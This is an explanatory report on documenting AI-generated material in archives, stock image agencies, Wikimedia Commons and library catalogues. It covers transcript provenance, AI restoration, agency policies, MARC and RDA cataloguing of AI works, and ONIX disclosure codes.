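An archivist who receives a novelist's chatbot transcripts has to find out whether they are complete and whether anyone has changed them after the conversation. An AI detector would not help, because everyone already knows that AI wrote part of the text. A conversation pasted into a word processor is easy to rewrite, so the archive should ask for a file exported directly from the chatbot service. Ideally, the author would download it with the archivist present.

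The visible text of a chatbot conversation may leave out important parts. The novelist might have uploaded a draft chapter, given the chatbot standing instructions, or asked it to rewrite an answer several times and kept only the last version. The archivist should ask about all of these, and about deleted conversations. The archivist also needs the date and the name of the model. If the export doesn't clearly show who wrote each turn, a reader could mistake the model's writing for the novelist's first attempt, or the other way round.

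Staff can check the exported conversations against those still visible in the author's account and compare their dates with those of the manuscript drafts. If a paragraph appears in a draft from March and in a chatbot answer from May, the model may only have repeated text that the author pasted into the conversation. Running the prompts again wouldn't establish who wrote the paragraph.

The catalogue should name the author and the AI system as participants, explain how the archive obtained the file, and list any gaps the author described. It should link the transcripts to the drafts they influenced. The National Archives of Australia recommends similarly linking important government documents to the prompts used to produce them. Novelists may have told a chatbot things about their health or family that they would never have put in a letter, so the archivist should agree on access restrictions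 with the author before transfer. If the author removes private passages, the archive should record where the cuts are, even if it can't reveal what was in them.

### Restored film and photographs

NARA and the National Archives of Australia wrote their AI guidance for the work of government agencies, and it does not cover AI restoration of old film and photographs. Murray and Sternfeld's broader principle is to document any alteration an AI tool makes, but each archive has to decide how to apply that to restorations.

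Restoration software can add a great deal to an image or film. Enlarging a scan to four times its width and height produces 16 times as many pixels, so at least 15 of every 16 have no counterpart in the scan. When the software raises a film from 16 to 48 frames a second, two-thirds of the frames show moments the camera never recorded. These additions may look accurate and may even be accurate, but nobody can confirm them from the film alone.

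Restoration software discards some of the marks in a scan and invents others, so no program can reliably recover the original scan from the restored copy. An archive should therefore store the untouched scan with its checksum and restore only a copy. The restored version needs its own catalogue number, a link to the scan, and a note of the software, version, settings, date and operator. The archive should also keep the physical photograph or film if it can, because a better scanner may later recover real detail that the first scan missed.

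A catalogue note won't help people who see the picture elsewhere. Murray and Sternfeld explain that aggregators and social media often strip a file's metadata, so the archive's accurate provenance record is no longer visible to people who find the file there. A caption within the image, such as "sharpened and colourised with AI, 2026", survives ordinary copying, although anyone can crop it out. On a film, the caption should stay on screen throughout, because people share short clips.

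The harm can spread to other collections if only the altered copy circulates. Suppose an archive restores a blurred 1910 portrait of a soldier, and the software turns a smudge on the cap into a crisp regimental badge. A relative finds the restored picture online, identifies the regiment from the badge, and later donates the picture to a local museum as a family photograph. The museum catalogues it under the wrong regiment. The museum's checksums will correctly show that the file hasn't changed since the donation, and staff have no reason to look for an earlier scan. If they run restoration software on the file, it will probably sharpen the invented badge further.

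A shared register might help the museum trace the picture. From 2017 to 2019, The National Archives, the University of Surrey and other partners tested one called ARCHANGEL, which Murray and Sternfeld describe. The participating archives maintained a shared blockchain that held a signature of each item's content and linked every curatorial change to the earlier versions. On a small collection of videos, the system could detect tampering even after a video had been converted to a different format. But it could handle only 256 minutes of audiovisual material, and every participating institution needed staff and equipment to run it. Most archives could more easily show the original beside the restored copy on the same web page and offer both in a single download.

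## Why do stock agencies and open image libraries follow different rules?

A stock agency sells permission to use pictures, so it has to consider whether anyone might sue the buyer. Getty Images and Shutterstock refuse AI-generated images from outside contributors, while Adobe Stock accepts them with a label. Wikimedia Commons, the free media library that supplies Wikipedia, sells nothing and accepts AI images that could be useful for education.

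### What the agencies sell

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the stock agency business because Getty wanted to buy Shutterstock. According to its *Final report* (2026), contributors (photographers and videographers) upload work to an agency's platform, where customers search for and license what they need. Contributors receive a royalty, usually based on downloads.

Customers are also paying for legal safety. Getty places no upper limit on the cost it covers for copyright claims against customers of its premium brand. Its cheaper brand, iStock, covers up to $10,000 per item under a standard licence and $20,000 under an extended one. Even the lower limit is high compared with what a picture earns. Shutterstock (2026) reported $165.7 million in content revenue and 98.7 million paid downloads for the second quarter of 2026, very roughly $1.70 per download. At that rate,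 one $10,000 payout would use up the revenue from about 6,000 downloads. An agency therefore has reason to avoid pictures with an uncertain legal history, even if few of them ever lead to a claim.

The CMA divides agency pictures into editorial and stock (also called creative in the trade). Editorial pictures show newsworthy events, people and landmarks, and mostly go to publishers and broadcasters. The seller promises that the event happened and that the caption is right. One supplier told the CMA that "no errors are acceptable here", because customers' reputations depend on accuracy.

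Buyers expect much less factual accuracy from a creative picture than from a news picture. An advertiser who licenses a photo of a smiling dentist doesn't mind if the dentist is an actor, but does need a model release, which is the person's signed permission. A generated image of a dentist who resembles no real person could serve the same purpose without a release, but selling a generated image of a flood as news would defraud the newspaper and its readers.

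### What each agency accepts

The agencies' rules diverged in 2022. Getty banned AI-generated images but still allowed 3D renders and editing in programs such as Photoshop. Its chief executive, Craig Peters, said the number of AI-generated images already in the creative library was "extremely limited", according to Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adobe Stock began accepting AI-generated images, as DIYPhotography reported in *Your AI-generated images are now welcome on Adobe Stock*. In 2023, Getty repeated its ban and named Adobe's own generator, Firefly, among the tools it covered, according to PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI*. By October 2026, iStock was promising customers an "always AI-free" library.

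Adobe's rules are the most detailed because it has to manage the material it lets in. Under Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, last updated in June 2026, a contributor must tick a box marked "Created using generative AI tools" for every generated image. Ticking a second box certifies that any people and property in the picture are fictional. If the picture shows an identifiable person, the contributor needs a model release. The guidelines are a little inconsistent about real people's names. Adobe forbids contributors to use them in prompts, but elsewhere it asks for a release if someone has done so.

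The guidelines forbid contributors from submitting several versions from one prompt, which should keep out the most obvious filler, but they set no limit on the number of uploads.

Adobe requires the label on a photograph edited with AI if the tool changed or added a main subject, but not if it was used only to extend the background or for "retouching to remove distracting objects or people". A contributor could photograph a town square, erase three bystanders with AI and sell the result unlabelled. An advertiser would rarely mind, but the photograph would mislead a historian using it to judge how busy the square was.

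Adobe also sorts AI images by how they look. If a generated image appears to come from a camera, the contributor files it under "Photos", so a buyer who searches only for photos will see AI images. Buyers can exclude them with a separate search filter, but the filter depends on contributors' labels. Adobe's *Generative AI photo submission guidelines*, updated in September 2026, tell contributors to check for anatomical errors and inconsistent lighting. Correcting these flaws improves the pictures and removes some of the clues librarians use to recognise AI work.

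Shutterstock's *Content Policy Updates* bar contributors from submitting AI images, but the company's library still contains some because it adds pictures that customers make with its own generator, which other customers can then license. This may be why PetaPixel wrote in 2023 that Shutterstock allowed AI submissions, although the policy prohibits them. Pond5, a video library that Shutterstock owns, says it "can no longer accept" AI material, which suggests that it once did.

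| Agency | AI images from contributors | AI images in the library | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty and iStock | Refused | iStock promises none | Contributors may still submit 3D renders and digitally edited pictures |
| Shutterstock | Refused | Yes, made by customers with its generator | Contributors must be able to prove they own what they upload |
| Adobe Stock | Accepted | Yes, from contributors | AI label; release for identifiable people; no multiple versions from one prompt |

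If the maker of the hedgehog picture book tried to sell one of its AI-generated illustrations, Adobe would consider it if it were labelled and the hedgehog had the right number of legs. iStock and Shutterstock would refuse it. However, Shutterstock could add a very similar image to its collection if a customer entered the same prompt into Shutterstock's own generator.

Neither Adobe's guidelines nor Shutterstock's policy gives a count of the AI images in its catalogue. For Adobe, a buyer could roughly estimate the number by running the same broad search with and without the AI filter. The estimate would miss unlabelled AI images, and it would measure what contributors offer, which may be very different from what customers buy.

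### The war pictures on Adobe Stock

In November 2023, Crikey reported that Adobe Stock was selling realistic AI images of the war between Israel and Hamas. One showed smoke rising over a city. The contributor had put "generative AI" in its title, but several small websites had published it with articles about the war without telling readers it was AI-generated.

The contributor had disclosed that the image was AI-generated, and the disclosure was lost only when the buyers published it. Adobe still responded with a rule for contributors. Its *Clarification on generative AI submission guidelines* (2023), posted on 22 November, banned AI content whose title implies that it shows "an actual newsworthy event". The 2026 guidelines extend the ban to prompts and keywords.

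The ban probably helps, since a picture editor searching for "Gaza" should now find fewer generated pictures. But it can't stop anyone from licensing a generated picture titled "Smoke over a ruined city" and putting it above a story about Gaza. Preventing that would require buyers to keep the label, or the file to contain a label that survives publication. The press body IPTC has a standard code for labels inside files, called the digital source type.

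The episode gives web archives a reason to save the agency's sales page as well as the news story, because the sales page may be the only evidence that the contributor disclosed the use of AI. That page could disappear if Adobe later removes the picture for breaking its rules.

### Who owns a generated picture?

Getty justified its 2022 ban partly by "open questions with respect to the copyright of outputs". The main question now has a fairly clear answer in the United States, where the Copyright Office protects only what a human authored. In 2023 the Office decided that copyright in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with pictures from Midjourney, covered the story and the arrangement of the images, but not the images themselves. In January 2025 it concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. Two months later, a federal appeals court ruled in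 *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work must have a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

Shutterstock reaches much the same conclusion for a different reason. Its page *Why was my content rejected as non-licensable content* tells contributors that they can't own AI images because the models "leverage the IP of many artists". Under American law, however, copyright depends on what a person contributed to the picture, not on how the model was trained. A picture made only by writing a prompt would have no copyright even if the model was trained entirely on licensed photographs, but someone who reworked a picture heavily could own the parts they added.

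An agency can sell a picture even if nobody owns the copyright. The customer pays for the search, the file and the promise of protection, but the contract binds only the customer. If a stranger copies the picture from the customer's website, the agency may have no copyright to enforce, and a rival agency could offer the same file. This is a serious problem for Getty's premium brand, which sells exclusive pictures, but it matters much less for a cheap picture that several agencies already offer.

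The lack of copyright is a fairly good reason for Getty's ban, but it doesn't explain Shutterstock's ban. By Shutterstock's own argument, no individual can own the pictures its customers generate, yet it licenses those pictures to other customers.

### Claims over training data

An agency could also face a claim from an artist whose work a model has imitated. The agency can ask the contributor of a photograph for the original camera file or neighbouring frames, but someone who submits a generated image has only a prompt and usually doesn't know what the model was trained on.

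Adobe puts this risk on the contributor. By submitting an image, contributors promise that they hold all the necessary rights, and Adobe declines to advise them on other companies' tools. The promise lets Adobe hold contributors responsible for an infringement, but it doesn't make one less likely, and a small contributor would struggle to cover a large claim.

Shutterstock's second stated reason for refusing outside AI images is stronger than its first. The company wants to pay artists whose work trained a model, and by September 2023 it had paid photographers more than $4 million from a fund for this purpose, PetaPixel reported. It can't verify which model made an uploaded picture, but it knows what its own generator was trained on because it licensed the data. That would justify treating images customers make with its generator differently from AI images contributors upload.

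Getty had some reason to include Firefly in its ban, even though Adobe trains Firefly on Adobe Stock, because that library includes AI-generated work. Adobe's *Submit generative AI content* lists Midjourney and DALL-E among the tools that contributors may use. In PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe's Promises to Creators* (2024), Adobe says it pays contributors a bonus for work used in training, including generative AI content. Firefly can therefore learn from pictures made by other companies' models, whose training data Adobe hasn't licensed. Contributors can't opt out of this training. However, Getty announced its ban before Adobe gave this account of the bonus.

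### Trust and income

Buyers' trust is a very good reason to keep AI images out of editorial collections. In the CMA's *Summary of Final Report* (2026), news organisations said they sometimes use social media pictures for breaking stories but don't regard them as a good alternative to agency pictures, partly because of doubts about authenticity. An agency that accepted AI-generated news pictures would lose much of this advantage.

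Buyers of creative pictures seem less worried. The CMA found that a material proportion of them already use some AI-generated or AI-modified content, and a quarter of those surveyed expect to use considerably more within two years. About half of customers gave the range of images as a reason for choosing a supplier, and 44% gave quality. Some buyers surely want human work, and iStock is counting on them, but the survey doesn't establish how many would pay extra for it.

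iStock's promise also covers less than it first appears to. In *"Always AI-free" says iStock*, Juniper (2026) points out that the company encourages customers to edit its human-made photographs with AI, replacing backgrounds and changing what the picture shows. Juniper used the tool to make a hot pink bath. The library stays free of AI, and the advertisements made from it do not. An archivist who finds an iStock credit on a 2026 leaflet can't conclude that the picture is as the photographer took it.

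Getty, Shutterstock and Adobe all sell AI image generators, but Adobe still accepts outside AI images. Protecting generator sales therefore can't be the whole reason the other two ban them.

An agency that sells its library as training data has another reason to keep it mostly human, because a company building an image model would presumably pay little for pictures it could generate itself. Shutterstock wants to become the "go-to provider" of AI training data (Shutterstock, 2026). Its Data, Distribution, and Services division, which also sells other things, brought in $56.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, a quarter of the company's revenue. That was 16% less than a year earlier, and content revenue fell by 17%, so the data business isn't yet making up for the decline in content sales.

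The more convincing explanation is that a bad AI image would harm Getty more than Adobe. Getty leads the British market for editorial pictures and sells premium exclusives, both of which depend on knowing where a picture came from. Adobe mainly sells design software, often bundled with stock pictures, and isn't among the main editorial suppliers that the CMA describes. A bad AI image can embarrass Adobe, as in 2023, but doesn't threaten its main business. This is an inference from the companies' positions, since none of them gives it as a reason.

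Getty and Shutterstock remain competitors with separate rules, which they would have had to reconcile if they had merged. Getty agreed to buy Shutterstock in January 2025, and the US Justice Department cleared the deal without conditions on 23 February 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In May the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) approved it on condition that Shutterstock sell its whole editorial business. The CMA did not object to combining their creative businesses, largely because it expected AI generators to compete increasingly with both companies. On 1 July, Ray (2026) reported in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* that Getty had called off the deal, and linked the decision to the CMA's condition. Margot Daly, who chaired the CMA's inquiry, called the decision "ultimately a commercial choice" in the regulator's *Getty abandons Shutterstock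 merger plans* (2026) and said the editorial sale had been at an advanced stage.

### Wikimedia Commons

Copyright has almost the opposite effect on Wikimedia Commons, where volunteers collect media that anybody may reuse for free. A picture that nobody owns suits that purpose well, and uploaders mark such files with a public-domain tag for works made by an algorithm. The legal risk comes from human creativity, because a person who arranged or reworked the output may own part of the result. In *AI-generated media*, Commons therefore asks people to make sure that an AI image does not contain enough human work to be copyrighted. Unlike Shutterstock, which wants to find an owner, Commons wants to be certain that a work has no owner or that the owner has released it under a free licence.

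The tag also shows that a model made the picture, but only for wholly generated works. A 1910 portrait sharpened with AI is out of copyright for other reasons, so it could carry an ordinary tag for old photographs.

Commons requires every file, whatever its media type, to be free to use and "realistically useful for an educational purpose". A Midjourney portrait of a medieval king could illustrate an article on Midjourney, but it would be a poor illustration for an article on the king because his face is made up. Commons also bars pictures that harass or defame living people, which matters more now that anyone can generate such pictures in seconds.

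Volunteers have disagreed about how much the AI page adds to these general rules. When they debated making it an official guideline (Wikimedia Commons, *Village pump/Proposals/Archive/2024/06*, 2024), one editor objected that it was mainly about whether AI images were legal and had little on whether they belonged on Commons. Another replied that most of the practical guidance was in a section on how to handle AI media.

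Commons has the added difficulty of supplying many websites with different policies. English Wikipedia generally discourages AI images, while some other language editions use them. In one case reported on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track software faults, the Wikipedia app suggested an AI image from Commons to someone editing an English article. The editor added it, assuming it was acceptable because other language editions already had it. The person who reported the problem asked for the app to filter out AI images where possible. That seems better than deleting them from Commons, which would take them away from the editions that use them.

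Deletion decisions are public and sometimes bitter. In one case, volunteers deleted a picture called "Female barbarian from space vs giant ant" and then refused a request to restore it. An editor complained in Wikimedia Commons' *Commons talk:Project scope* that the written rule no longer matched practice. The editor pointedly proposed adding that administrators can delete an image even when another Wikimedia site is using it, and that listing several specific uses won't save it if enough participants vote to delete it. The complaint is about the usefulness rule and would apply equally to a hand-painted image.

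An open image library's test of whether a picture is "educational" is looser than a stock agency's test of whether it can license the picture safely, and two groups of volunteers could easily reach different decisions about the same picture. But after the library deletes a picture, the file's name, the arguments and the result stay on public pages. Adobe can also remove an image or close an account for breaking its rules, and it tells contributors who think it made a mistake to contact support. A researcher would have no way to find out what Adobe removed or why unless the contributor published the correspondence.

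## How does a catalogue record that AI made a work?

Library catalogues have no equivalent of Adobe Stock's tick box for generated images, so cataloguers have to put that information in fields designed for other purposes. Their choice of field determines which searches will find the work.

### What the author field is for

Part of a catalogue record describes the publication itself, including its title and number of pages. The rest links it to the people who made it, to related works, and to subjects and genres. In a MARC record, the main author goes in field 100 if it is a person or 110 if it is an organisation, and other contributors usually go in 700 or 710.

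Cataloguers take authors' names from an authority file, a shared list that gives one standard form of each name. A reader who clicks on a name can then find everything the library has by that person, even if the title pages spell the name differently. Hovde (2024) explained in *Who wrote this??*, a talk at the University of Maryland's libraries, that this is one of the main ways readers look for works.

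If a catalogue listed ChatGPT as an author, clicking on its name might bring up a poem, a tax guide and a story about hedgehogs. Most readers would have little use for that list, but it might help someone who studies AI-generated books or wants to avoid them.

### Ghosts, a spaniel and a computer program

Cataloguers were debating non-human authorship long before chatbots, mostly because of books attributed to spirits. According to *When is an Author Not an Author?* (Hovde, 2023), nineteenth-century codes generally followed the title page, so a book that claimed to come from a dead person's spirit would probably have been listed under that person's name. The American Library Association's 1941 rules made the medium the author instead. The Anglo-American rules of 1978 made the spirit the author again, and cataloguers added "Spirit" in brackets to distinguish the books a novelist wrote while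 alive from those a medium later took down.

The question of software authorship came up in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of prose and poetry by a program called Racter. A librarian asked colleagues how to catalogue it and described their answers in the journal *Library Computing*. The head cataloguer suggested treating the program and its programmers as a corporate author. An English professor objected that Racter was under thirteen and had not had a bar mitzvah, so nobody could hold it morally accountable. The US Copyright Office registered the book in 1985 with Racter as the author and the programmers and illustrator as the copyright holders, according to Oliver and Echols in *Robots in the Catalog*.

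Resource Description and Access (RDA), which followed the Anglo-American rules in 2013, was the most permissive about non-human authors. In its original text, a "person" could be a fictitious character or "a real non-human entity". A cataloguer could list Barbara Bush's springer spaniel, Millie, as the author of *Millie's Book*, which the dog supposedly dictated to her. The original text doesn't mention AI, but Hovde concludes that it would have allowed a program as an author.

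A rewritten version called official RDA, published in 2020, limits responsibility for a work to real human beings and groups of them. It follows an international model in which an agent must be able to act deliberately, have rights and be held accountable. Cataloguers can now link Millie to the book only as a "related entity", which doesn't show what she supposedly contributed. Spirits may still qualify, because the model defines a person as someone who lives "or is assumed to have lived" and official RDA still has an element for mediums. Hovde considers the position unclear. A dead novelist contacted through a Ouija board might therefore count as an author when ChatGPT doesn't, which makes some sense because the novelist was once a person whom readers could identify.

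Libraries are still moving from the original text of RDA to the official one. The Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC), whose member libraries contribute records under common standards, is phasing in official RDA between May 2024 and April 2027. The countdown to the end of the original text began in May 2026, according to minutes of the RDA Steering Committee (2026).

### The PCC's answer

The PCC issued guidance on AI-generated works as an FAQ. Ethical AI and Librarianship's *PCC FAQ* (2025) dates it to November 2023 and describes a four-page document with eight MARC examples. Hovde dates its release to February 2024.

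The PCC treats an AI system as software. Cataloguers enter its name in the authority file as a title, as they would for any other program, and link the book to it as a "related work" in field 730. Hovde gives the example of a book whose title page credits ChatGPT as the writer. The cataloguer copies the title page, including that credit, into field 245 and names ChatGPT in field 730.

The record has no field 100, so ChatGPT isn't listed as an author. According to Oliver and Echols, the PCC also wants cataloguers to list the people or organisations that used the AI or edited its output, and to add suitable notes and subject or genre terms. A cataloguer who disagrees can't add ChatGPT to the Library of Congress authority file as a person, because all contributors to that file must follow the PCC's rules.

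In January 2026, this guidance still applied only to original RDA. The PCC updated the FAQ in May 2026, the month the countdown began, but its announcement doesn't list the changes. A library that based its procedures on the 2024 version should compare it with the update. The PCC is unlikely to have started accepting AI as an author, since official RDA is stricter about authorship than the original RDA it replaces.

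### A record for the hedgehog book

Suppose the library asks the publisher of the hedgehog picture book how it was made and gets an honest answer. ChatGPT wrote the story, Midjourney made the pictures, and "Polly Bramble" is a pen name for the person who typed the prompts. A record based on the 2024 guidance might include these fields (the dollar signs mark the parts of each one):

```
245 04 $a The hedgehog who could not sleep / $c by Polly Bramble.
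500 __ $a Publisher states that ChatGPT wrote the text and Midjourney made the pictures.
650 _0 $a Hedgehogs $v Juvenile fiction.
655 _7 $a AI art. $2 aat
655 _7 $a AI-generated content. $2 aat
655 _7 $a Computer-generated literature. $2 lcgft
700 1_ $a Bramble, Polly.
730 0_ $i Related work: $a ChatGPT.
730 0_ $i Related work: $a Midjourney.
```

Field 245 gives the title and the name on the title page. The 500 note is free text and the only field here that records what each system did and where the library got the information. Field 650 gives the subject. The book is about a hedgehog, so "Artificial intelligence" doesn't belong there. The 655 fields give the genre, using terms from the Library of Congress and the Getty's *Art & Architecture Thesaurus*.

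Field 700 is the most debatable. Under official RDA, cataloguers can copy what a book claims about itself, but they must judge whether the claim is true before turning a name into a searchable heading. Polly Bramble is acceptable as a pen name for a real person, but the record doesn't call her the author because that person wrote only the prompts.

The fields produce these results in a typical catalogue:

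| Reader's search | Does it find the book? |
|---|---|
| Title: hedgehog | Yes |
| Author: Polly Bramble | Yes, as a contributor |
| Author: ChatGPT | No |
| Title: ChatGPT | Yes, if the catalogue indexes field 730 with titles |
| Subject: artificial intelligence | No |
| Genre: AI-generated content | Yes, with every other book that has this term |
| Keyword: Midjourney | Yes, mixed with books about Midjourney |

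A parent who searches for hedgehog stories will find the book but may not notice that AI made it, because a results list often shows little more than the title, the cover and a name. Oliver and Echols point out that notes are searchable only by keyword, so a reader will find a note about AI only by opening the full record or searching for AI.

They also compare the practices of three American universities. One puts known or suspected AI use in the summary, field 520, because most public catalogues display that note first. Another follows the PCC and always adds a note on how much of the work AI did. The third returns such books to the supplier without cataloguing them. For a picture book, the summary seems the best place to record AI use, because far more parents would see it there than in field 730.

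A reader who wants to avoid AI-generated books can filter out the genre term, but that removes only labelled books. In about five minutes, Hovde found roughly half a dozen AI-related titles in the University of Maryland's catalogue, all of which disclosed their use of AI. One record listed "Midjourney AI V5.2 2023" as a corporate contributor responsible for the cover. Clicking that heading wouldn't lead to the hedgehog book, whose record lists Midjourney as a related work under a different form of name.

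### Is "related work" too vague?

Cataloguers also use "related work" to link a film's soundtrack to the film. A reader who sees "Related work: ChatGPT" can't tell whether ChatGPT wrote the book, translated it or contributed one chapter, because the PCC's guidance uses the same label for all three. *Cataloging computer-generated resources* (Hovde, 2025) evaluated the guidance and suggested alternatives. In the 2024 talk, Hovde accepted that treating AI as software works well in the authority file, but found "related work" unsatisfying when catalogues have labels as exact as "free translation of work". Hovde also doubted that it matches how readers search.

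The simplest alternative is to keep field 730 and change the label:

```
730 0_ $i Generated by: $a ChatGPT
```

Original RDA lets cataloguers invent a label if no existing one fits. Official RDA is more restrictive, and the PCC's list of labels had no suitable term when Hovde spoke, so somebody would have to propose one. Hovde thought this would take a lot of planning for relatively little gain.

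Hovde was more enthusiastic about using existing MARC fields, such as 567, a note on methodology that can already mention algorithms:

```
567 __ $a ChatGPT generated the text $b ChatGPT $2 naf
```

Field 567 combines a plain sentence with a standard name that a computer can index, and it describes the AI as part of the process instead of as another work. But few cataloguers use it, so a library would have to check that its catalogue displays and indexes the field.

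A third option is to create a vocabulary of AI processes that cataloguers could use in field 657, which records the activity that produced the material. Scholars could then search for everything made with a particular system under one standard name. Someone would have to update the list constantly, though, because AI companies often release and rename models.

"Generated by" seems the best of these for readers, despite Hovde's doubts about the effort. It uses a field that libraries already fill in and is much easier to understand. Separate labels for text, pictures and translation would be better still, because many books use AI for only one of them.

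### Labelling a book on suspicion

The hedgehog record depends on an honest answer from the publisher. SHARE, a group of libraries in Illinois, has proposed a rule for books whose publishers say nothing. Its *Member Comment Requested for the Proposed AI/ Computer-Generated Material Policy*, open for comments until 13 February 2026, would require labels on items that "are or appear to be AI-generated", even if only the text or the pictures came from AI. Where no AI system is named, the cataloguer needs a "reasonable suspicion". By April, Bellizzi, Perryman and Wiegand were teaching the procedure to SHARE's cataloguers in *AI Materials in the Library* (2026).

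SHARE's worked example is *I Want to be a Firefighter* by "Peter J." The firefighters have strange eyes and unreadable badges, and the main characters change age and drawing style from page to page. The author's photograph also appears to be AI-generated. The sample record lists Peter J. as the author in field 100, includes a note that the book "appears to have been written and illustrated using AI", and uses the genre terms "Computer-generated literature" and "AI art".

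The rule helps libraries avoid favouring publishers who conceal their use of AI. If libraries label only the books whose publishers disclose it, readers may assume that a person wrote every unlabelled book. Several signs suggest that Peter J.'s book was made with AI, so a label is probably right.

Some of SHARE's other clues are weak, such as the author having no authority record or website. Libraries create authority records as they catalogue an author's books, so a first-time author often won't have one. Suppose this clue is present for 90% of AI-generated books and 80% of first books by human authors. A cataloguer who thought there was a 20% chance a book was AI-generated should then raise the estimate only to about 22%. A librarian quoted in FlowingData's *Libraries dealing with generated books* (2025) gives more weight to finding 30 titles by one author, all from the past two years and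 none with a review. The accompanying text acknowledges that a small online presence may just mean the author is new.

The sample record also keeps the cataloguer's caution in the note, which uses the word "appears", but not in the genre terms. Anyone who filters by genre will therefore see Peter J.'s book beside those whose publishers confirmed that they used AI. SHARE also asks cataloguers to apply "Computer-generated literature" to every work that AI made in whole or in part. Read literally, that would include *The Funny Bear's Very Scary Journey*, whose human author used Midjourney only for the pictures.

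A wrong label can spread because libraries copy one another's records through OCLC, a cooperative that runs a shared worldwide database. If a cataloguer labels a human author's book as AI-made and uploads the record, other libraries may import it. Correcting the original won't necessarily correct their copies. A session at the Core Forum (2026), a conference for library staff, covered the ethics of adding records for suspected AI books to OCLC.

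A missing label also misleads readers, but the library can add one if better evidence turns up, whereas a wrong label may damage the author's reputation before the library corrects it. Cataloguers should therefore ask the publisher first and keep unconfirmed suspicions out of the genre fields and the shared database. A local note could give the grounds for suspicion and the date so that readers can judge the evidence themselves, for example "Illustrations show signs of AI generation; publisher did not reply to enquiry, March 2026".

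### When AI wrote the record

Libraries also use AI to write summaries and assign subjects, and they need to keep that separate from AI's role in the book. MARC field 883 records where the data in another field came from. If a model wrote the summary of the hedgehog book, the two fields might look like this:

```
520 __ $8 1\p $a A hedgehog asks six other animals how to fall asleep.
883 0_ $8 1\p $a [name of model or process] $d 20261205 $q [library's code]
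```

The matching codes after `$8` link the fields. The 0 after 883 means that a machine generated the whole summary, and a 1 would mean that it generated part of it. The other parts give the process, the date and the library responsible. A cataloguer can also add a confidence score, which is useful for subject terms that a program assigned.

Field 883 describes only the record. A 1950 memoir with an AI-written summary needs field 883 but shouldn't have an AI genre term. If a person catalogued the hedgehog book without AI, its record needs the genre terms but no 883. A library that confused the field with the genre terms could label thousands of old books as AI-generated because it had used a model to describe them. Public catalogues may not display field 883, so a library that wants readers to know that AI wrote a summary should also say so in the summary.

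German libraries and publishers also distinguish between using AI to catalogue works and labelling works made with AI. The *Gemeinsame Erklärung zum Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a joint statement by two national libraries (DNB and TIB) and the book trade association (Börsenverein), describes AI-assisted cataloguing as a legal part of library work. It reports that scholarly publishers are developing a standard label for publications made with AI.

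Rules for AI-written catalogue data are unfinished. Cohen and Chou (2026) argue that libraries must disclose when AI has generated any of this data. In a June presentation, RDA Toolkit (2026) described how the working group on AI had moved from asking whether libraries should use AI with RDA to defining standards for the results.

### What publishers declare

Publishers send information about their books to shops, wholesalers and libraries in a format called ONIX, which the standards body EDItEUR maintains. If a publisher has declared AI use in its ONIX data, a cataloguer may not need to guess whether AI was used.

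ONIX had codes for synthetic audiobook voices before it had one for AI authors. The list in EDItEUR's *ONIX Code Lists Issue 63, October 2023* (2023) includes male, female and unspecified voices, and a voice based on a real actor, whom the publisher should name. Code 09 is for a generative AI model that created text, images or other content. EDItEUR added it in 2023, and BookNet Canada's *ONIX Codelist 62 released* (2023) explains that publishers would typically combine it with the role "assisted by". A BookNet Canada sample looks like this, without the explanatory text:

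```
<Contributor>
  <SequenceNumber>3</SequenceNumber>
  <ContributorRole>Z01</ContributorRole>
  <UnnamedPersons>09</UnnamedPersons>
</Contributor>
```

Z01 means "assisted by". ONIX therefore treats AI as a contributor, with a code from a list called "Unnamed person(s)", while the PCC treats it as a related work. A program that converts ONIX into MARC has to be set up to move the information to a different kind of field, or the disclosure may be lost. In *Proces or guide for assessing AI-generated content in ebooks?*, a message to other librarians, Chau (2025) reported that a colleague had noticed a mention of AI content in GOBI, a system for ordering academic books, and asked whether others had thoughts on carrying such information into the catalogue.

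"Assisted by" also doesn't show how much the AI did. The same two codes could describe a novelist who had a chatbot rewrite one paragraph and another who had it write most of the book. The librarian Robin Bradford told American Libraries that when copyright records mentioned "text generated by AI", she couldn't tell whether that meant 10% of a book or all of it. A publisher can give the AI a more specific role, such as illustrator, but the code still doesn't measure its share of the work.

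The Audio Publishers Association's *AI Narration Naming Guidelines for audiobooks* make the publisher responsible in most cases for identifying AI narration. Under the guidelines, a publisher that used AI for only a small part of a production should consider a label if AI tools created more than 10% of a voice. An hour of synthetic speech in a ten-hour recording by one narrator could therefore go unlabelled.

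Disclosure depends heavily on the publisher's honesty. In BookNet Canada's *Aspects of AI in ONIX* (2023), EDItEUR advises reputable publishers to identify AI products because some resellers limit or ban them. Like library bans, these rules give publishers a reason to hide AI use, and ONIX can't detect when a publisher has wrongly left out code 09. Newstalk ZB's *AI books are becoming more common* reports that New Zealand's booksellers' association relies on a "high trust model" with publishers. It also reports that some New Zealand councils unknowingly bought AI books for their libraries and later returned them.

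Publishers can now also declare that a book contains no AI-generated content. BookNet Canada's *ONIX Codelist 74 released* (2026) announced two new codes for this in August. Code 55 links to a certificate from an outside scheme, such as Books by People or Proudly Human, and code 56 links to the publisher's own declaration. The link must lead to a page about the specific book, not a scheme's home page. In October, BISG, the American book industry's study group, published an article by EDItEUR's director, Graham Bell, on how to use ONIX for both kinds of statement.

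EDItEUR describes the codes as exploratory, and the certificates don't all mean the same thing. Some schemes allow a little AI use for ideas, research or spellchecking, and some don't cover illustrations or AI-narrated audiobooks. A picture book with human text and Midjourney pictures might therefore qualify for a "human" certificate. A library that copies such a claim into its catalogue should name the scheme and say what it covers. An outside certificate is probably better evidence than a publisher's declaration, but how much better depends on whether the scheme examines drafts or accepts the author's word.

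## Can provenance travel with the file, and will it last?

A catalogue record can describe AI's part in a work precisely, but it stays in the library's database when somebody copies the file. So the restored 1910 portrait of a soldier could reach a local museum without the archive's note about the sharpening. The archive's checksum can't verify a resized copy either, because resizing changes the file.

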